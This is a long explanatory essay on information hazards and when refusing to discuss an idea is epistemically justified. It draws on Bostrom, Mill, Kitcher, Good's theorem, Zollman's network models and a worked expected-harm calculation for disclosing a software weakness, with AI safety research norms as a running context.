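# When declining to discuss a dangerous idea is epistemically justified

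## What an information hazard is, and what declining to discuss can mean

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011). It is now common in biosecurity and artificial intelligence (AI) safety, where people use it, often shortened to "infohazard", to explain why they will not publish a finding or discuss an idea. AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from doing serious damage through accident or misuse, and some of what they learn could help someone do that damage. They may also be reluctant to discuss the field's reputations, funders and favoured theories for more ordinary reasons.

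A security researcher who has found a weakness in popular software that its maker has not yet repaired might refuse to tell a journalist how an attack would work. When a new colleague asks whether an institute's one respected research programme has failed, a researcher there might answer that discussing the question would do harm. Both may call the matter an infohazard. The security researcher can say who would misuse the details, what they would do with them, and that the danger will end once users have installed the repair. The colleague cannot tell from the institute researcher's answer whether he has a similar reason, perhaps that a less careful group would inherit the programme's funding, or simply dreads the conversation.

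### Bostrom's definition and typology

Bostrom's full definition covers a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information could do harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". Since the definition concerns risk, information can be a hazard even if it never causes harm. *What are information hazards?*, a 2020 explainer by the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which can count as a hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. According to the explainer, though, the term requires some specific reason to expect harm. For a general sense that there might be a risk, it recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard", since otherwise the label would fit the whole of biology.

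The information must also be true, so it is unclear whether the term covers ideas that nobody has verified. *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, proposed a separate name for ideas that would be hazardous if true but are probably false. The distinction is useful because someone who calls a speculative idea an infohazard implies that it is sound while declining to give the argument for it.

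Harm in this definition means harm to somebody, even if the overall effect is good. Bostrom points out that when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the criminal faces an information hazard, though the arrest may be good. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should keep quiet.

Bostrom sorts hazards by the way the information travels, and distinguishes six modes.

| Mode | Where the risk lies | Example |
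|---|---|---|
| Data | In specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen |
| Idea | In a general notion, even without details | The thought that a fission reaction could make a bomb |
| Attention | In pointing to something already public | Constant talk of defence against viruses, which suggests to an attacker that viruses are a promising weapon |
| Template | In a model that others copy | A bad role model |
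| Signalling | In what speaking reveals about the speaker | A serious academic who takes up a topic that attracts cranks and loses standing |
| Evocation | In the manner of telling | A vivid account that stirs a state of mind which dry prose would leave alone |

AI safety researchers who decline to discuss something are usually worried about data hazards, idea hazards or attention hazards. Attention hazards matter because a common objection to declining is that the information is already public. Discussing public information can still help an adversary, who must search among countless ways to do harm, by picking out the most potent ones. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

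He also classifies hazards by the damage they do, and many of them don't involve weapons. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a rival will grow stronger by learning something. A norm hazard is the risk that information will upset the shared expectations on which a useful norm depends. For example, people who learn that corruption is common may stop being honest themselves. An embarrassment hazard is the risk of distress or lost reputation when awkward facts about oneself come out. A recognition hazard threatens a social fiction that survives only while nobody openly acknowledges what everybody knows, and Bostrom's example is two gentlemen who both pretend that one of them has not passed gas.

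The man at the institute is also talking about an information hazard, according to this list. A frank answer would embarrass the programme's founders and might help a competing group. If most of the staff already believe that the programme has failed, it would also stop them from pretending otherwise. The label therefore fits both refusals, and a listener cannot tell from it whether the speaker fears a catastrophe or awkwardness at work.

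Embarrassment can damage inquiry, and some privacy can protect it. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates, which found that members voiced less dissent once detailed transcripts of their meetings were published, and that the quality of debate seemed to fall. But Bostrom set out only to catalogue the harms of information, not to weigh them against its benefits, and he expects that in many cases the best response to a hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. In some cases the danger comes from partial information, and the remedy is to supply more. He also warns that policies of secrecy have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on them.

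### The dispute over the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objects to the broad usage of "infohazard". In *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* (2022), he imagines a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt the average person, who might even profit by selling it, but society would much prefer that nobody knew. He would keep "infohazard" for the stranger case of information that harms the person who learns it, who would therefore say "Don't tell me that". His standard example is a spoiler for a half-read novel. The word had picked up mystical connotations from this personal sense, and he worried that people would carry them over to secrets that are dangerous in a much more mundane way. For those secrets he first favoured "sociohazard", then a commenter's "outfohazard", and finally settled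 on "exfohazard".

Some people use the new word, but it has not replaced the old one. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post replied that people in biodefence already used "infohazard" in the broad sense. The same commenter had earlier suggested "cognitohazard" for knowledge that harms the knower. Convergence Analysis had likewise treated harm to the knower as a subset of Bostrom's category, and considered the narrow use of "infohazard" a mistake.

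In practice, Yudkowsky's distinction affects how much the listener's consent matters. If the information would hurt only the listener, the listener can weigh the risk and ask to hear it anyway. If it would help someone attack third parties, the listener's consent doesn't settle whether to share it. If it would hurt only the speaker or the speaker's employer, most people would call it a secret, and "hazard" is a misleading name for it. A person who invokes an infohazard can remove most of the ambiguity by saying who would be harmed.

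Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk, but later definitions have shifted the term to the information itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of AI risks, uses "information hazards" for information that may be harmful to share, and LessWrong's reference entry, *Information Hazards*, also uses the term for information. The difference is small but matters in practice, because a risk depends on who tells what to whom and when, while a label on the information suggests that it is dangerous in every conversation. The older phrase "forbidden knowledge" is even less precise. *Scientometric analyses of studies on the role of innate variation*, a study of research on athletic performance, uses it for knowledge that journal editors think dangerous, that religious or moral authorities prohibit, or that researchers obtained by unethical means.

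### Four ways of declining

Declining to discuss something can mean not inquiring into it, not telling a particular person about it, not publishing it, or not letting others discuss it. These choices differ in who bears the burden and in what remains possible afterwards.

Not inquiring means choosing not to investigate a question. The entry *Information hazard* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, distinguishes suppressing the acquisition of information from suppressing its spread. Bostrom lists reduced investment in discovery among the alternatives to bans and secrecy. This approach silences nobody, but it also means that nobody finds out whether the feared result is real. The security researcher has already inquired, but perhaps no one at the institute has ever made the comparison that would show whether the programme works.

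Withholding information from one person still leaves it with everyone else who has it. The security researcher keeps the fault from the journalist but tells the software's maker, who can repair it. People can choose whom to tell based on risk, but also based on loyalty. *Self-Censorship Orientation* (Sharvit, Bar-Tal and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which Israeli Jews imagined learning that members of their own group had harmed Palestinians. Participants were more willing to tell people close to them than more distant people, especially those outside the group. To an observer, this pattern would look much like careful vetting.

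If researchers don't publish their work, the public can't check it, but a smaller group still can. Researchers sometimes avoid having to choose whether to publish by studying a similar but harmless question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a study of how much AI helps people develop weapons may break national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often measure how much AI helps with a benign task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. They can publish the result, but the evidence about the real danger remains limited.

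Stopping others from discussing a matter requires power over them. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, call it hard censorship when an authority such as a government, university or journal prevents an idea from spreading, and soft censorship when people use or threaten ostracism or damage to reputation. They exclude rejection for low scientific quality, so an editor who turns down a bad paper is not censoring it. They add that this distinction is hard to enforce, because a reviewer who dislikes a paper's conclusion can exaggerate its flaws. Unlike other ways of declining to discuss an idea, stopping others binds people who may not share the estimate of harm. A researcher's good reason to stay silent may therefore not justify silencing a colleague, and a director who forbids staff to raise a topic needs a stronger case than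 an employee who would rather not talk about it over lunch.

### Taboo and self-censorship

A conclusion can be taboo without being dangerous. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) surveyed professors about conclusions that have some empirical support but are "nonetheless taboo", meaning that anyone who mentions the supporting evidence can expect formal or informal punishment. This definition concerns what happens to the speaker, while an information hazard concerns what could happen to anyone as a result of the speech. An idea may be both, since a community can punish people for raising something that would help a poisoner.

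Hazard restraint is declining to discuss something because of a reasoned belief that discussion would help cause harm. Taboo avoidance is declining because others would punish the question or the answer, or because discussing it feels improper. Telling the two apart in practice requires tests that don't rely only on the speaker's own account.

Self-censorship is a broader term. Sharvit and colleagues define it as intentionally and voluntarily withholding information when no formal obstacle prevents its release. They limit it to factual information that the person believes to be valid, and leave out opinions, to separate self-censorship from conformity. Kováts and Rónay use the term more widely in *Self-censorship in academia*, written for the Council of Europe. They also apply it when scholars do not pursue or share their own ideas, or hesitate to give a professional view because they expect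 disagreement. The wider usage suits AI safety better, because much of what people there might withhold is judgement, such as how likely a disaster is or whether a line of work has failed. In this sense, self-censorship means withholding a view or finding that one would otherwise state, for whatever motive.

The motive can be generous. Kováts and Rónay list fear of sanctions, a belief that speaking would change nothing, personal gain, and "prosocial" motives such as protecting other people. They also count preserving unity and an institution's image as prosocial. So the man at the institute may sincerely feel that he is protecting others when he is protecting the institute's reputation. Kováts and Rónay add that self-censorship can become unconscious, and that people sometimes find reasons for their silence afterward. His sincerity is therefore weak evidence that a hazard exists.

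### Two senses of "epistemically justified"

Epistemic justification concerns knowledge and the grounds for belief. A refusal to speak can have it, or lack it, in two senses.

In one sense, a refusal is justified when it rests on a well-supported belief about harm. The security researcher has seen the attack work and knows that users have no fix, so she has good grounds to think that publishing the details would help an attacker. Vague unease is not enough, and neither is the mere fact that a respected colleague is uneasy.

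The other concerns whether the group can still discover and correct its mistakes after the refusal. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats epistemic norms as a research community's standards for accepting, sharing and challenging claims, and traces them to the sociologist Robert Merton's ideals of open sharing and organised scepticism. Its proposed code for the field makes an exception for information hazards, but includes a procedure for adjudicating them. In a pilot check of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. One person coded a very small sample, so the figure is only indicative. If it is roughly right, refusing to discuss a result in this field removes one of the few chances to catch a mistake.

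A refusal can be justified in one sense and not the other. Suppose the security researcher tells nobody, not even the software's maker. Her belief about the harm is as well founded as before, but no one else can confirm the weakness or repair it. The man at the institute may have no good grounds for his belief, yet do little damage if his colleagues speak freely and an outside review of the programme is under way. Every refusal, from one unanswered question to a whole organisation's policy, has to be judged in both senses, and being justified in one is no evidence of being justified in the other.

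They do affect each other over time, because an estimate of harm is itself a claim that may be wrong. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that even senior biosecurity professionals have different thresholds for what counts as an infohazard, and that newcomers struggle to learn what counts as one. If these professionals never explain their thresholds to anyone, nobody can find out whose is too low.

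Neither sense settles the moral question. The forum's *Information hazard* entry notes that the right way to treat a hazard depends partly on moral views, such as whether knowledge is good in itself and whether restricting liberty is wrong. A promise or kindness may also be reason enough to keep quiet. But even someone who cares only about preventing harm has reason to protect the group's ability to correct itself. Bostrom suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry is itself an information hazard, a norm hazard, because habits of truth-seeking are fragile and people may destroy them by allowing themselves convenient exceptions.

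## What silence does to a group's knowledge

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a lone, ideally rational decision maker can never expect to do worse by looking at free information before choosing. This is one of the clearest arguments for telling people things, but it depends on several assumptions, and many of the serious arguments for keeping quiet concern situations where one of them is false.

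### Free information and the lone decision maker

Suppose a gambler can accept or refuse a bet with a 60% chance of winning 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10. She judges each option by its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Accepting without knowing the result has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and refusing has an expected utility of 0, so she accepts. If she could learn the result before choosing, she would accept only when she was going to win, and her expected utility before learning it would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Perfect information is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4 to her.

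Less reliable information helps less. If a tipster is right 80% of the time, whether the bet will win or lose, the bettor should follow his advice, which raises her expected payoff from 2 to 4. If he is right only 55% of the time, her chance of winning is still about 55% even after he predicts a loss. She therefore accepts the bet whatever he says, and listening to him neither helps nor harms her.

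Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, sets out what the proof requires. The information must be free and true, and it must answer a fixed question that has exactly one correct answer in any situation. The decision maker must maximise expected utility and update her beliefs by conditioning, which means that when she learns a fact, she adopts the probabilities she had previously assigned on the supposition that it was true. Gathering the information must also not change the odds, so the theorem does not cover a gambler who changes her horse's chances by upsetting it when she inspects it. The result is usually credited to Good, but Janina Hosiasson had published a forerunner in 1931, as Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, and Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note.

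The theorem concerns expectations, and true information can still mislead in a particular case. Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to him. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so he stays in. If he learns that it is not raining, the average for going out rises to 10, and he goes. If it is windy, he gets 6. Without that information, he would have stayed in and got 8. He should still ask whether it is raining, because asking gives him an average of about 9.3, compared with 8 if he doesn't ask.

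Vague information can do worse than that. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a player can bet on odd or even, gaining 4 if she is right and losing 6 if she is wrong. With no information, she refuses both bets. Now suppose the numbers are arranged around a dial. She is given the true number and its two neighbours, but is told only that the true number is one of the three. If the number is 1, she learns that it is 4, 1 or 2. Two of those are even, so she bets on even and loses 6. She would also lose 6 if the number were 2, 3 or 4. The information is true, but the possible answers overlap, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Someone who drops hints about a secret may leave listeners in a similar position.

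Philosophers disagree about how to describe such exceptions. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false". Wheeler sets out the traditional view that the supposed exceptions all involve some hidden cost of learning. Neither position gives a careful reasoner much excuse for avoiding direct answers to plain questions. Pettigrew also describes Graham Oddie's version of the theorem, which is about beliefs rather than decisions and says that, under similar conditions, gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs.

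### When other people act on the information

Good's guarantee that free information cannot lower expected utility applies only to the person who learns the information. That person may be an attacker or a defender, and an attacker who benefits from free details of an unrepaired weakness may harm other people.

Information can harm a group even when nobody in it means any harm. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) analyses a market in which people trade claims to next year's corn before they know whether the year will be good or bad. If an outsider could announce the answer before trading began, risk-averse traders would pay him to keep quiet. The announcement would enrich people who happened to hold the right claims without producing any more corn, so it would add another gamble to the one traders already faced.

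Insurance is a simpler example of the problem. Two farmers know that hail will destroy one of their crops, each worth 100, but not which. They plan to sign a contract to share whatever survives, which would guarantee each of them 50. If a forecaster names the unlucky farm before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to sign, so before the forecast each farmer is in effect gambling on 100 or nothing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find a related effect in liability insurance. Information about risk helps people prevent accidents, but it also exposes them to the chance that insurers will class them as bad risks, so its overall social value may be negative.

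Hirshleifer accepts that his conclusion changes once people can use information to produce more. If the farmers could move the threatened crop under cover, for example, the forecast might be worth more than the lost insurance. The insurance agreement also survives if the farmers sign it before hearing the forecast, so his argument is often one for delaying the information.

He also shows why a group should be wary of people who keep information to themselves. In his numerical example, everyone holds claims to 200 units of corn in a good year and 80 in a bad one. A trader who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell his bad-year claims and end up with about 333 units. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust and everyone still gets 200. The trader's extra corn comes from the people who bought his worthless claims.

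### When the listeners reason badly

The theorem also fails for people who don't update their beliefs correctly. Suppose a nervous gambler hears from the tipster who is right 55% of the time, and treats every prediction of a loss as decisive. She accepts the bet only when he predicts a win, so her expected gain is 0.6 × 0.55 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.45 × 10 = 1.5. Without the tipster, it would have been 2.

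Some institutions withhold information for this reason. Bostrom mentions that courts cultivate ignorance to keep juries impartial and that researchers do so to avoid bias, as when patients in a drug trial do not know who received the placebo. Both practices aim for a more accurate verdict, and both are narrow. The patients know that there is a placebo, and the researchers find out who took it when the trial ends. A person who claims that colleagues would misread a finding should be able to say what mistake they would make and why explaining the finding would not prevent it. The nervous gambler, for example, would be safe if someone told her how weak the tips were.

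### When a group agrees too early

A group of good reasoners can also go wrong by sharing evidence too quickly. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example in which four medical researchers compare a familiar treatment with a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each works on the treatment they think is better, so only two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to come out slightly against it. (Each had a 40% chance of doing so, and would have had a 60% chance if the new treatment were worse.) After all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher puts the chance at only 46%. All four then work on the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

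This bad luck happens 16% of the time. If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would still have favoured the new treatment, with about 56% confidence, and would have tested it again.

Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, in which researchers saw only their own results and those of the researchers they were linked to. In a ring, each researcher was linked to two others, while in a complete network everyone saw everyone's results. Over 10,000 runs for each arrangement, rings settled on the better treatment more often than complete networks, but took much longer. He also tried every possible network of three to six researchers, and found that six-person networks with fewer links were generally more reliable. In a group with few links, a run of bad results discourages only a few people, and the others keep testing.

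*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit occurs only in a small part of that range. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With groups of ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points once the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring reached the right answer in every run and the complete network in 99.12% of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

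Limited communication helps accuracy when the group is small, each round brings little data and the rival theories are hard to tell apart. These conditions may describe AI safety rather well, but Rosenstock and colleagues point out that nobody knows which real communities match which models. They also cite two models in which groups that communicate more do better, one where researchers often try the less promising option anyway and one where biased members try to sway the rest.

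They also doubt that researchers who are short of good data should respond by sharing less of it. A group can protect itself from early agreement and still let everyone see all the evidence if some stubborn members go on testing an unpopular theory, or if the group demands more data before anyone drops one. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that diversity matters mainly for difficult problems and that methods of preserving it can have serious drawbacks, including slower agreement. In several experiments he reviews, groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when their members saw less of each other's work. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that methods of preserving diversity can do harm when a community is slow to agree on a successful theory.

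Even where less communication helps, Zollman's model gives little support for refusing to discuss an idea at all. The researchers in his ring still test the new treatment and tell their neighbours what they find. The group fails when nobody tests the treatment any more, and a norm against inquiry would stop the testing from the start.

Groups sometimes agree early because people share their conclusions without the evidence for them. In a standard example that Zollman describes in his overview, people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think most of the marbles in it are red or blue. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but has heard three others say "red", so says "red" too. Everyone after that does the same, however many blue marbles they draw. They could avoid the error by showing each other their marbles. In experiments, players who ignored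 the crowd and trusted their own draw gave useful information to those who came later. A junior researcher who calls an idea hazardous because three senior colleagues did is in the fourth person's position, and learns more by asking each of them what evidence they have.

### Mill's argument from fallibility

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the classic case against silencing people. He argued that those who suppress an opinion because they think it false assume that they cannot be mistaken. The opinion may be true, or it may contain part of a truth that the accepted view leaves out. Even if it is wholly false, people who never hear it defended forget why they reject it.

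Mill argued that we are entitled to rely on a belief when others have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed. Someone who relies on a belief while denying others that opportunity gives up the best reason for trusting it. This was Mill's answer to the objection that everyone has to act on fallible judgement, and that keeping quiet is one more action.

Mill also considered people who would suppress an opinion because they think it harmful, whether or not it is false. He replied that the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion, and needs discussion as much as the opinion itself. This applies to hazard restraint, which depends on an estimate of harm. If the man at the institute will not discuss whether its programme has failed, or why discussing it would do harm, his colleagues cannot correct him on either point.

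Mill's argument works better for opinions than for instructions. People can understand why software should be secure without debating the steps of a working attack. Mill also allowed that the occasion matters. A newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone for shouting it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. The danger comes from telling that crowd at that moment, so it doesn't justify keeping the opinion out of print.

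DaemonicSigil (2023), in *Self-censorship is probably bad for epistemology*, applied a similar argument to LessWrong, where many users avoid discussing anything that might help make AI systems more capable. According to the post, people avoid drawing attention even to published papers they think important, and keep their views on the main ingredients of advanced AI to themselves. The habit also harms conversations on other subjects, because a person avoiding one idea must also avoid related ones. A group that hopes to make AI safe then struggles to discuss large parts of the problem. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has similarly argued that secrecy deprives researchers of feedback on their work.

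DaemonicSigil offers no measurements, and one commenter complained that the title suggests an argument about self-censorship in general, while the post covers only AI capabilities. But the mechanism is plausible, because it is hard to judge whether a safety method will work on future systems without discussing what those systems will be like. The author still would not publish the design of a very powerful AI or of a nuclear weapon made from a microwave oven. The post mostly proposes ways to keep discussing ideas among fewer people, including trusted groups that share research privately, an address where outsiders can send ideas, and forum posts that only established members can read.

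### What others infer from silence

People also draw conclusions from what they don't hear. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studied this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). It is often sensible. For example, a New Yorker who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States can dismiss the rumour, because the newspapers would have reported it. But this reasoning can fail. In a newspaper article, *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg describes telling a friend that extreme poverty had fallen greatly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard about it.

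Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, lists the conditions that Goldberg thinks a belief based on the absence of a report must meet to count as knowledge. Some source must be disposed to report on the subject, must reliably discover and publish what happens there, and must have had enough time to do so. The person must not have come across a report, and must be in a position where one would have reached them. Bayruns García gives the example of a white worker in Detroit in the 1980s who hears that the police routinely stop black drivers for no good reason, and rejects the claim because his newspaper has not reported it. The claim is true, but he cannot tell that prejudice has made the newspaper unreliable on this subject.

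Self-censorship breaks the same condition. Suppose a listener starts out 50% confident in a claim. In an open community, someone would speak up for the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The probability that the claim is true and nobody speaks up for it is 0.5 × 0.05, and the probability that it is false and nobody speaks up for it is 0.5 × 0.95, so if she hears only silence, she should lower her confidence to 5%. Now suppose self-censorship cuts the 95% to 20% and leaves the 5% unchanged. Silence is then almost as likely if the claim is true (80%) as if it is false (95%), so her confidence should fall only to 46%.

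| | Chance that a true claim finds a voice | Confidence after silence | Confidence after a supporting voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Self-censorship | 20% | 46% | 80% |

A listener who knows about the self-censorship only loses information, but one who doesn't will lower her confidence to 5% when the evidence supports lowering it only to 46%, and will think she has good reason to. Surveys suggest that such mistakes are common, since silence also distorts people's impressions of what their colleagues believe.

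Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. If ten experts each decided independently whether to speak, at the rates in the second row, silence from all ten would lower her confidence to about 15%. But people who share a taboo, or a rule about hazards, tend to keep quiet together, so ten silences with one cause may be little more evidence than one. Some of the experts may also never have looked into the idea. Bostrom notes that important subjects can go unstudied because the ablest researchers protect their reputations by choosing more respectable ones.

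An open refusal therefore harms a group's knowledge less than a hidden one. A researcher who answers "I have a view on this and I'm not going to share it" warns listeners not to count her silence as evidence. If she changes the subject, they may conclude that there was nothing to say. Openness does carry a risk, because an adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may infer, as Bostrom points out, that it is valuable. That risk exists only where there is an adversary, so it doesn't excuse the man at the institute for pretending that nobody doubts the programme.

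### Kitcher's case for limiting inquiry

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that some inquiry is wrong because of what it does to people who are already badly off. In *Unacceptable Images*, he describes the "scientific faithful", who oppose every attempt to limit science for moral, political or religious reasons. His best-known argument against them, first published in 1997, concerns research into whether disadvantaged groups have less natural ability than others.

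Kitcher's argument depends on a political asymmetry and an epistemic one. The political asymmetry is that if people come to believe a disadvantaged group is less able, its members' lives get worse, while evidence against the belief brings them no comparable benefit. The epistemic asymmetry is that people in a prejudiced society give that belief more credit than the evidence warrants. An ideal reasoner cannot expect an inquiry to push her beliefs in a particular direction; if she could, she would already have changed them. But in the public Kitcher describes, even ambiguous results are likely to strengthen the prejudice. He therefore thinks that the research can be expected to harm the group, and that scientists have a duty to refrain from it. *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement* describes this duty as holding whatever results the research is likely to produce.

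Kitcher presents this as an application of Mill. According to Eigi's *Two Millian Arguments* (2012), he holds that Mill valued free expression chiefly because it lets people pursue their own idea of a good life, so inquiry loses its protection when it takes that pursuit away from the underprivileged. Kitcher opposes formal bans because he expects them to worsen the underlying social problems. He has considered whether universities should actively discourage the research, but according to Mercer's *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences* (2020), he concluded that researchers should avoid it.

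Eigi answers with a different reading of Mill, taken from the philosopher Helen Longino. On this view, free discussion matters because critics can expose biases that researchers cannot see in themselves, including background assumptions that make weak evidence look strong. If prejudice distorts a field, the field needs more critics, particularly from the groups it describes. This reply is persuasive about researchers but weaker about the public, who may read the headline and never see the criticism.

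Others attack the premises. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) argues that several of them are unconvincing. Mercer, also a critic and the head of a Canadian society for academic freedom, concedes that the argument rests on widely accepted ideas about how badly people reason on controversial subjects and how reluctant they are to change their minds. But those ideas apply to everyone, including whoever decides which research is too dangerous.

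Hicks defends pushing racist and sexist science to the margins, but doesn't claim that this improves the science. Hicks argues that the usual complaint, that such scientists don't respond properly to criticism, misses what is wrong with them, and that their odious moral views are sufficient grounds for marginalizing them. A merit of this argument is that Hicks openly gives a moral reason.

If everyone knows that scientists avoid a question, the lack of evidence for the harmful answer no longer counts against it. People who already believe that answer can say that nobody has found the evidence because nobody is allowed to look for it. Kitcher may still be right that research would do more damage than silence, but he has to weigh this harm too.

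### Which reasons are epistemic

A reason for silence is epistemic if people can expect the silence to make their beliefs more accurate. Blinding a drug trial meets this test, as does asking reviewers to write down their judgements before they confer. So does letting two teams work separately for a while on a hard problem with little data. In each case, people withhold information for a time so that what they eventually share will be more reliable.

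Most reasons for hazard restraint are moral or practical. The security researcher keeps the details of the attack from the public because they are accurate and would improve an attacker's knowledge. Hirshleifer's traders want to avoid a financial risk. Kitcher starts from a claim about how people misjudge evidence, but he asks scientists to prevent injury to the disadvantaged. If researchers at the institute keep quiet to protect its funding, their reason is also practical, and perhaps respectable.

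A practical reason for not discussing an idea can outweigh the loss of knowledge, but it is not evidence for or against the idea. If the staff agree not to ask whether the programme has failed, they cannot later cite the lack of criticism as a sign that it is working.

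## Estimating the harm that discussion could do

Whether a practical reason for silence outweighs the lost knowledge depends on how much harm discussion would cause. Anyone who has to decide can estimate this by taking six questions in order:

1. Who would misuse the idea?
2. What do they lack now?
3. Would hearing the idea supply it?
4. How much damage could they then do?
5. How soon would they get the idea anyway?
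6. What would defenders, meaning anyone who could reduce the danger, gain by hearing it?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because an early answer can settle the matter. If the only people who want to cause the harm already know the idea and are short of money or materials, another account of it doesn't help them. The security researcher can answer the first three questions easily. The man at the institute would have to name the less careful group he is worried about and explain what it would do with the money.

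### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has found a weakness in a system that many people depend on. The numbers here are illustrative, and they could be in money or any other measure of harm, as long as harms and benefits are in the same units.

She thinks there is a 2% chance in any year that some group is trying to attack the system and has everything it needs, except perhaps knowledge of a weakness. She puts the chance that this weakness is the missing piece at 20%, and the chance that a published account would reach the group in a form it could use at 50%. Multiplying these gives 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002, or a 0.2% chance each year that publication enables an attack. A successful attack would do 1,000,000 in harm, so the expected harm is 2,000 for each year in which attackers have the information because of publication. If they would have found the weakness in six months anyway, publication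 gives them the information only half a year early, and the expected harm is 1,000.

In general, the expected net benefit of speaking is

B − p × L × T

where B is the benefit to defenders, p is the yearly chance of the loss if attackers have the information, L is the size of the loss, and T is the number of years by which speaking brings the information forward.

If publication is worth 1,500 to defenders, its net benefit is 500, so it is better than silence. But she could also tell only the people who maintain the system. Suppose they could achieve 80% of the benefit, and there is a 5% chance that the information would leak to attackers.

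| Choice | Benefit to defenders | Expected cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publication | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Telling only defenders | 1,200 | 50 | 1,150 |

Telling only defenders is the best of the three. If she had compared publication only with silence, she would have published and lost 650. There are many options between publication and silence, and an estimate that leaves them out can lead to the wrong choice even if every number in it is right.

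The estimates will usually be rough. Since p is a product of three guesses, it will be eight times too high if each guess is double what it should be. Uncertainty can change the answer even when the middle guess stays the same. Suppose she thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.02%, 0.2% or 2%. The average is 0.74%, because the highest guess raises it far more than the lowest guess lowers it. The expected harm of publication then rises to 3,700, which makes publishing worse than silence by 2,200. Telling only defenders still has a net benefit of 1,015.

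The same arithmetic can justify silence about almost anything, since one can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous loss. One protection is to require a specific story about who would do what with the information. Another is to count unlikely benefits as well as unlikely harms. If she counts a one in a million chance that discussion causes a catastrophe, she should also count a one in a million chance that it prevents one, perhaps because a listener notices something she missed.

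### How soon they would get it anyway

Counterfactual availability is how soon and how easily a potential misuser would get the information if the speaker stayed silent. In the example, it determines T, and changing it can reverse the decision. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Time until attackers would find it anyway | Net benefit of publication | Net benefit of telling only defenders | Best choice |
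|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 1,300 | 1,190 | Publication |
| 6 months | 500 | 1,150 | Telling only defenders |
| 2 years | −2,500 | 1,000 | Telling only defenders |
| 15 years | −28,500 | −300 | Silence |

Publishing a weakness is best if attackers would find it on their own within about eight weeks. If they would take longer, it is better to tell only defenders. Saying nothing is best only if they would take more than 12 years.

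These figures assume that defenders gain the same amount however soon attackers would learn of the weakness. In practice, defenders gain less from hearing about it early if everyone is about to learn of it anyway. A repair also limits T. If the maintainers can fix the weakness in a month, an attacker who learns about it today has at most a month to use it, even if he would never have found it himself.

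A speaker can estimate T by asking whether anyone has published the idea, how long it took her to think of it, and whether she relied on data or training that few others have. An idea that came to an amateur in an afternoon is probably familiar to specialists. But a criminal with little training may never think of something that an expert finds obvious. T can therefore be close to zero for a government laboratory and many years for a lone attacker, so it is worth estimating separately for each.

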